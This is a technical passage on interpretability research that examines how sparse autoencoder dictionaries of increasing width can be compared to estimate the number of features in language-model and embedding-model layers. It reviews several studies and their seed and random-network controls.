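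Even an exact capacity would give only an upper bound on G, because a layer with room for a billion features may represent ten thousand. The bound also depends on k and ε, which nobody knows for a real network, and the expression for the necessary number of dimensions includes an unspecified constant. The theory therefore can't yet rule out an estimate as too high, but it does show that a layer of ordinary size could represent a very large number of features.

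Garg and colleagues' work also complicates matching directions. They construct features that have almost the same direction but can still be read separately with a linear readout, because each feature is read along a different direction from the one that stores it. Merging near-identical directions before counting would wrongly combine these features. The construction needs long vectors, though. If the storing and reading vectors all have a length close to 1 and the allowed error is small, the directions of different features must be nearly at right angles.

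### Telling a finite count from a long tail

The most direct evidence is the slope of the matched count. For each doubling of the width, a researcher can calculate

s = log₂(matched count at 2J / matched count at J)

If the list of features is finite and the dictionaries are already wide enough to include all of them, s is close to 0. If each widening only adds rarer features, s stays close to 1. Values in between are ambiguous, because undertraining, tiling and inconsistent splitting can all slow the growth.

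A slope of 0 doesn't prove that the list of features is finite, because the training data can contain too few examples of the rarer features for a dictionary to learn them. Suppose that the list is endless, that the i-th most common feature has frequency 0.5·i^(−1.6), and that a latent needs 1,000 examples to learn its feature. A billion tokens contain enough examples of only the 3,600 most common features. Ten billion tokens raise this to about 15,400, and 100 billion to about 65,000. The table compares three idealised cases.

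| Width | 20,000 features, ample data | Endless list, ample data | Endless list, 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| 16,384 | 16,384 | 16,384 | 15,400 |
| 32,768 | 20,000 | 32,768 | 15,400 |
| 65,536 | 20,000 | 65,536 | 15,400 |

The three curves are identical up to width 8,192. At larger widths, a shortage of data produces a plateau as sharp as the one from a finite list of features. Training on ten times as much text would distinguish the two plateaus. The finite list's plateau would stay at 20,000, while the one caused by the data shortage would rise from 15,400 by a factor of 10^(1/α), or about 4.2. Repeating the same text wouldn't distinguish them, because it adds no new examples of rare features.

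The frequencies of the matched latents help to interpret a plateau. If the rarest of them occur barely often enough to be learned, the plateau is probably due to limited data. If even the rarest occur much more often than learning requires, there may be no more features to find, or the remaining features may be much rarer.

While the curve is still rising, a researcher can examine the latents that gain a match at each new width. If the rise comes from a long tail of rare features, these latents should activate less often than those matched at smaller widths, and on inputs that the narrower dictionary reconstructed badly. If they activate only on inputs where an older latent was already active, they may be pieces of a split feature or cover small parts of a continuous one, although a separate, more specific feature, such as jazz within music, would show the same pattern.

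Falling frequency alone is weak evidence, because doubling the width at a fixed k halves the average latent's frequency whatever the features are. Checking whether the common latents remain as the dictionary widens is more informative. Peng and colleagues found that wider dictionaries had about as many common latents as narrow ones, plus a longer tail of rare ones. Clusters from k-means, by contrast, all became smaller as their number grew. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, they also compared latents that persisted at every larger width with those that did not. In a random pair with one of each, the persistent latent was more common 80–92% of the time.

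Both results are consistent with a dictionary that learns the most common features first. They can't show how many features there are in total, and the order depends on the text. A feature for chess openings may be among the most common in a collection of chess books but too rare to learn from a collection of legal documents. Two researchers studying the same layer could therefore find different plateaus if they use different text. A plateau is good evidence of a finite count only if it stays in the same place as the text becomes larger and more varied.

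## What the comparison has found in language models

Comparing dictionary widths on language models has not yet produced a firm feature count. The early estimates, both with heavy caveats, were 512–1,024 features in a tiny model and over 100,000 in a larger one. Later studies measured agreement between dictionaries without converting it into a count, but readers can work out from some of their figures how the number of matches grows with width.

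### The 2022 attempt

Conjecture trained its own language model, a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters (learned weights), on Wikipedia text. Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream, which had 256 dimensions in this model. Each layer also contains an MLP, a block that works in a larger space, here with 1,024 dimensions. Conjecture trained dictionaries of up to 102,400 latents on the MLP's activations, using a range of L1 penalties.

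The results differed clearly from those on synthetic data. In the second layer, which Conjecture considered roughly representative of the others:

- No latents were dead, even in the largest dictionaries.
- The MMCS between dictionaries of different widths never exceeded about 0.4. There was a band of higher agreement, but it may have continued beyond the largest width.
- The combined loss score dropped sharply at one width but had no clear peak.

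A random direction in 1,024 dimensions has a cosine similarity of only about 0.14 with its best match among 102,400 random candidates, so an MMCS of 0.4 looks well above chance. If every latent had either a perfect match or one at chance level, an MMCS of 0.4 would mean that about 30% had a perfect match.

However, the true chance level may be higher than 0.14, because MLP activations are mostly positive. If all the minus signs are removed from two random directions with normally distributed entries, their cosine is about 0.64. If the learned directions leaned even moderately towards positive entries, that could explain much of the 0.4.

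Conjecture based its tentative feature count on the absence of dead latents rather than on agreement between dictionaries. Since no latents had died, it reasoned that even the largest dictionaries might be too small, and it gave "over 100,000" as a lower bound based on very weak evidence. That would be about 400 features per residual stream dimension, or 100 per MLP dimension. Conjecture didn't find this absurd, since the model's vocabulary was of a similar size. If the number was right, extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training them.

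But spare latents can also stay alive, especially when the penalty weakens with width, as it did here. Conjecture listed seven possible reasons why the language model's results differed from the synthetic ones.

| Possible reason | Test or remedy |
|---|---|
| The dictionaries were too small | Train larger ones |
| The directions had not converged, although the losses nearly had | Train for longer |
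| A feature covers a range of directions rather than one | Vary each feature's direction slightly in the synthetic data |
| Real activations contain background noise | Add noise to the synthetic data |
| MLP activations are mostly positive, unlike the synthetic data | Use positive synthetic features, or study the residual stream |
| The synthetic data had too few features per dimension | Add more features |
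| The synthetic data had the wrong correlations or frequencies | Vary both |

The results support a count above 100,000 features only if they arose because the dictionaries were too small. In case noise was the problem, Conjecture also suggested training several dictionaries with different seeds or data and averaging their most similar directions.

In a later comment on Conjecture's report, Lee Sharkey called the language-model results underwhelming and strongly suspected that the autoencoders had been undertrained. Sharkey also regretted publishing a specific number, because many people seemed to have read too much into it despite the caveats. Leaving out the number, or all the language-model results, might have prevented this. Sharkey added that the features sparse autoencoders learn are probably too fine-grained, in which case even a well-trained dictionary would give too high a count.

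### A smaller model in early 2023

Sharkey and colleagues then tried a much smaller language model. It also had six layers, but its residual stream had only 16 dimensions and its MLP had only 64. They trained dictionaries on the third layer's MLP activations. The plots from this model were much closer to the synthetic ones than the 2022 plots were.

They very tentatively estimated the number of features at between 512 and 1,024. After labelling some of the latents, they estimated that roughly 600 were easy to label because each responded to one recognisable thing. One such latent activates on the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr".

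Their slides give labels for a random sample of 31 latents. The labels include Greek letters, decimal points, units of time or distance, and the "9" in dates such as 19xx. The slides mark six of the 31 latents as possibly or definitely responding to several unrelated things, and one as possibly dead. Three others have labels that combine unrelated things, such as the word "parking" and the token "Im".

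That leaves 21 clear latents, or 68%. The highest-numbered latent in the sample is 984, so the dictionary probably had 1,024 latents. 68% of those would be about 700. With a sample this small, the margin of error is about 170 either way, so the result is consistent with the estimate of 600.

A latent that is easy to label isn't necessarily a separate feature. Three of the 31 latents respond to scores or upvotes in some form, and they could be three features or pieces of one. The network may also have features that people find hard to describe.

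The estimate amounts to 8–16 features per MLP dimension, compared with about 100 in the 2022 report. The 2022 model has 1,024 dimensions, so it would have about 8,000–16,000 features at 8–16 per dimension. Nobody knows whether the ratio stays the same as models grow, and Sharkey and colleagues listed that question among their next steps.

If undertraining caused the earlier mismatch, as they suspected, the 2022 results contain little information about the number of features. But they had changed both the language model and the synthetic data since then, so the better match doesn't prove that undertraining was the cause.

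### Two groups of latents

In June 2023, an analysis of another small language model showed what an average such as 0.4 can hide. The model's MLP had 128 dimensions. The analysis used six dictionaries, whose widths doubled from 256 to 8,192. They had the same L1 penalty but different random starting points.

Most latents in the dictionary of 1,024 had a cosine similarity near either 0.3 or 1 with their closest match in the dictionary of 8,192. The lower group looked almost exactly like what random directions would produce, so these latents were unrelated to the directions in the larger dictionary rather than poor copies of them.

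How close a latent's best match was in one larger dictionary also predicted how close it was in another. Most latents from the dictionary of 1,024 had a close match in both the 2,048 and the 4,096 dictionary or in neither, which supports the idea of a persistent feature.

The number of latents with a good match rose with width, but their share fell. At width 256, 249 latents (all but seven) had a match above 0.5. At width 4,096, fewer than a quarter did, or at most about 1,020. The number of matches therefore grew at most about fourfold while the width grew 16-fold.

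The layer may have had about 1,000 features, or 8 per dimension, which is close to the estimate from early 2023. This count is uncertain because the same penalty may not have suited every width, and the wider dictionaries may have needed more training.

The analysis could not determine what the unmatched latents were. They might have been dead, fitting noise, or representing real features that the larger dictionary happened to miss. If many were real features, the number of matches would underestimate G.

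### How much two runs share

Some of the disagreement between widths is due to chance, and Paulo and Belrose's comparisons of runs with different random seeds give an idea of how much. Two runs shared 42% of their latents on Pythia 160M and 30% in the wider dictionaries for Llama 3 8B.

Paulo and Belrose's other results rule out the simple explanation that the model has far more features than the dictionary has latents and each run finds a random selection of them. Under that explanation, if two selections of 32,768 features share 42%, the model should have about 32,768/0.42, or 78,000 features. Paulo and Belrose also trained nine dictionaries on Pythia with different seeds. If each run made a random selection, a latent would have no match in any of the other eight dictionaries with a probability of 0.58⁸, or about 1%, but about 35% of latents had no match.

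Some latents are much more repeatable than others. The share of latents with no match in any other run fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. The nine dictionaries contained about 100,000 latents that appeared in only one run (9 × 35% × 32,768). Either the model has very many features that are hard to find, or many of these latents are not features.

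Latents found in more runs had better descriptions on average, but many found in only one run also had good descriptions, so interpretability doesn't settle how many features a model has. Paulo and Belrose concluded that researchers should treat a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the model's features.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2 and switched off random groups of stable and unstable latents. Because unstable latents were active less often, the researchers switched off four times as many of them. Removing the stable latents still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more. Fragments of words appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. A count of matched latents may therefore leave out many minor features but include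 most of those that matter for prediction.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the count also depends on the type of autoencoder, even on the same GPT-2 layer and at the same width, with just over 60 latents active at a time.

| Design | Stable latents | Unstable latents | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 81% | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| TopK | 52% | 10% | 0.89 |

The L1 dictionary had about 13,300 stable latents and the TopK dictionary about 8,600. Both dictionaries were for the same model, so at least one of these numbers is a poor estimate of G. The L1 dictionary showed more agreement but reconstructed the activations less well, so we can't choose its figure based on agreement alone.

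Changing the training method can also raise agreement between dictionaries trained from different seeds. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that its modified method raised agreement considerably for both ReLU and TopK dictionaries of about 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

Agreement can also be too high if runs start from the same point. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect this contributed to the good matches other researchers found between dictionaries for neighbouring layers. *Aligned Training* attributes the apparent stability of archetypal autoencoders, another design, to shared initialisation. Anyone comparing published dictionaries of different widths should therefore check how they were initialised.

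### A language model for molecules

A clearer pattern appears in a language model that writes chemical formulas. In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) trained a 25-million-parameter transformer on SMILES, a notation for writing molecules as strings of characters (ethanol is CCO). The model had six layers, numbered 0 to 5, and a 512-dimensional residual stream.

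For each layer, they trained L1 dictionaries of 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 latents and compared each with the larger ones. The table shows the MMCS with the next larger dictionary and the number of latents whose best match had a cosine above 0.9. The counts are the published shares multiplied by the widths.

| Layer | MMCS, width 2,048 | MMCS, width 4,096 | Matches, width 2,048 | Matches, width 4,096 |
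|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 950 | 930 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1,620 | 3,360 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1,390 | 3,040 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1,190 | 2,670 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 920 | 2,490 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 720 | 2,160 |

Random directions would give an MMCS of about 0.16. Varadi and colleagues see the strong agreement at layer 1 as a sign that the model relies on a stable set of simple chemical features there. Agreement falls from layer 1 to layer 5. They suggest that broad features may split into narrower ones in the deeper layers, or that the latents there may mix several meanings, but they left this for future work.

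From layer 1 onwards, the number of matches at least doubled when the width doubled, so there is no sign of a limit in these layers. In layers 2 to 5, the share of latents with a match also rose with the width. Conjecture expected this share to rise while the width was below the true number of features, but three widths are too few to tell where the rise would end.

Layer 0 is the exception, and it fits Conjecture's argument about dictionaries that are too wide. The number of matches stayed at about 940 while the MMCS fell. The earlier formula for ideal dictionaries, G ≈ J·(MMCS − r)/(1 − r), gives 1,130 features at width 2,048 and 1,180 at width 4,096, using the published random baselines for r. The two estimates should be this close when both dictionaries are wider than G.

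However, another measurement by Varadi and colleagues gives reason to doubt this estimate. They replaced the model's activations with each dictionary's reconstruction and measured how much the model's prediction error rose. Wider dictionaries raised the error less in every layer except layer 0, where the increase was 0.031 at width 2,048, 0.046 at 4,096 and 0.042 at 8,192. A wider dictionary could have done at least as well by copying the narrower one, so the larger dictionaries at layer 0 may have had a poor penalty setting or trained badly. Either problem could have produced the plateau. Repeating the comparison with several seeds and penalties would test the estimate of about 1,150.

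### Persistence in text-embedding models

Peng and colleagues trained the widest range of dictionaries. They studied gemini-embedding-2, which has 3,072 dimensions, and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which has 4,096. For each model, they trained TopK dictionaries on about 90 million embedded texts, repeatedly doubling the width from 512 to 131,072 and raising k in steps from 32 to 128.

In both models, about 70% of the directions at width 4,096 were persistent, meaning that they had one-to-one matches at all five larger widths at a threshold of 0.7. Peng and colleagues see this as evidence that wider dictionaries keep a stable set of features and add to it, rather than splitting every feature into smaller ones.

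The number of persistent directions is more useful than their share for estimating G. The table shows this number at three widths and the results of two controls. In one, Peng and colleagues trained a second dictionary of the same width from a different seed. In the other, they replaced the narrower dictionary with one trained at k = 128 and left the wider ones unchanged.

| Model | Width | Persistent | Matched in second seed | Persistent with k = 128 |
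|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 512 | 303 (59.2%) | 470 (91.8%) | 221 (43.2%) |
| Gemini | 4,096 | 2,974 (72.6%) | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,405 (58.7%) |
| Gemini | 32,768 | 15,881 (48.5%) | 17,856 (54.5%) | 12,893 (39.3%) |
| Nemotron | 512 | 259 (50.6%) | – | 210 (41.0%) |
| Nemotron | 4,096 | 2,841 (69.4%) | – | 2,607 (63.6%) |
| Nemotron | 32,768 | 12,750 (38.9%) | – | 13,609 (41.5%) |

In both Gemini and Nemotron, the number of persistent directions grows more slowly at larger widths but is still far from a plateau. For Gemini, it grew nearly tenfold between widths 512 and 4,096, but only 5.3-fold over the next eightfold increase in width. The slope s, which is 1 if the count doubles when the width doubles and 0 if the count plateaus, fell from 1.10 to 0.81 for Gemini and from 1.15 to 0.72 for Nemotron.

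The slowdown is probably stronger than it appears in these numbers, because the test gets easier as the width increases. A direction in the dictionary of 512 needs a match in eight larger dictionaries, while one in the dictionary of 32,768 needs a match in only two.

#### How much is chance?

The seed control suggests that much of the slowdown could come from variation between training runs. At width 32,768, about 16,900 Gemini directions were not persistent, and about 14,900 had no match in a second dictionary of the same width. If mostly the same directions failed both tests, variation between runs would account for nearly nine tenths of the non-persistent directions. The slowdown would then be weak evidence that the dictionaries are running out of features.

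The narrowest dictionary shows the opposite pattern. At width 512, 209 directions were not persistent, but only 42 lacked a match in the second seed. Most of the others must be directions that appear in both runs but are missing from at least one wider dictionary, as merged features would be. Comparing only seeds would have made the narrowest dictionary look the most reliable of the three.

The total number of persistent directions barely changed with the seed. When Peng and colleagues compared the alternative dictionaries with the same larger ones, they found 293, 2,979 and 15,998 persistent directions, all within about 3% of the original numbers. The count can be repeatable even when nearly half the individual directions are not, so a small spread between seeds does not show that the count is correct.

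#### Sparsity, training and data

The control with k = 128 tests whether raising k with the width causes the growth pattern. At width 32,768, both larger dictionaries already had k = 128, so all three had the same sparsity. The persistent count fell for Gemini and rose slightly for Nemotron. The narrower dictionaries mostly did worse with k = 128, which Peng and colleagues take as support for raising k with the width. In both models, the count still grew about fivefold from width 4,096 to 32,768, so changes in k don't explain the slowdown.

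Training length might affect how many directions persist at large widths. Almost all the dictionaries were trained for a million steps, or about 2 billion inputs. With the original settings, each latent was active on an average of 128 million inputs at width 512 but 4 million at width 32,768. The widest Gemini dictionary was trained for twice as long as the widest Nemotron one, which may partly explain why more Gemini directions persisted at width 32,768.

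The dataset also had only 90 million different texts, so each appeared about 23 times in a standard run. If a latent needs 1,000 different examples to learn a feature, a dictionary of any width would miss features that occur in fewer than one text in 90,000.

The matching rule can accept too many latents or too few. A threshold of 0.7 accepts some mixtures of features, as the latents for letter prefixes showed, and matching by direction can miss latents that activate on the same texts. When Peng and colleagues matched latents by activation instead, 60% of Gemini's and 66% of Nemotron's persisted at width 4,096, so the main result doesn't depend on comparing directions.

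When dictionaries of 16,384 latents were trained on different collections of text, such as sources built from Wikipedia and sources that were not, between 26% and 59% of their directions matched. For principal component analysis, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero. Many latents therefore don't depend on one particular collection, but a count from a single collection would still include some that do.

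The earlier studies examined the internal layers of models that predict text one token at a time. An embedding has to summarise the subject of a whole text, so it may contain more about broad topics and less about grammar or the next word. Peng and colleagues call the residual streams of language models a natural next test.

### Would an untrained network give the same result?

Dictionaries might agree because of patterns in the text, regardless of what the network has learned. Peng and colleagues found about 11,000 latents in the widest dictionary for the Gemini embedding model that activated on much the same texts as a latent in the widest one for the Nemotron embedding model. They suggest that different models may share the same underlying features. But both dictionaries came from almost the same collection of texts, so some of the matches may reflect the texts.

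As a control for this, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on several Pythia models with random weights, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each dictionary, they had a language model describe 100 latents and tested how well the descriptions identified the tokens that activated each latent. The scores were similar for trained and random networks. They were much lower in a second control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, which removed any consistent link between words and activations.

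Latents from the random networks were simpler, though, and tended to activate on only one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while the random networks showed no such change. Heap and colleagues suggest that the input text already has a sparse structure that random networks preserve or strengthen. In a test without language, they found that a small random network made even noise easier to reconstruct from a few latents.

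They also trained dictionaries of different widths on Pythia 160M, from 16 to 128 latents per dimension, and found similar quality scores at every width. But they didn't compare the directions in these dictionaries, so their results don't show whether the latents of a random network persist as the width grows.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested agreement between dictionaries trained with different seeds rather than different widths. They repeated their GPT-2 experiment on a copy of the model with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, leaving mostly unstable ones, across a wide range of matching thresholds. Agreement therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one, but interpretability scores did not, because descriptions of the random network's latents could still score well.

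This is encouraging for the width comparison, but low agreement between seeds doesn't prove that a random network has no features to count. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, but the dictionaries had only 16,384 latents. If the activations mainly record which token is present, separate runs could divide the less common tokens among their latents in different ways. A wider dictionary might then give each token its own latent, and agreement between seeds would rise.

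In that case, the feature count from a width comparison on the random network could level off near the size of the vocabulary, even though the matches had nothing to do with learning. Training dictionaries of the same widths on a trained model and a randomised copy would test this. If the two curves were similar, the count would mostly reflect the text. If only the trained model had many persistent directions, those directions would be much better candidates for features the network had learned.
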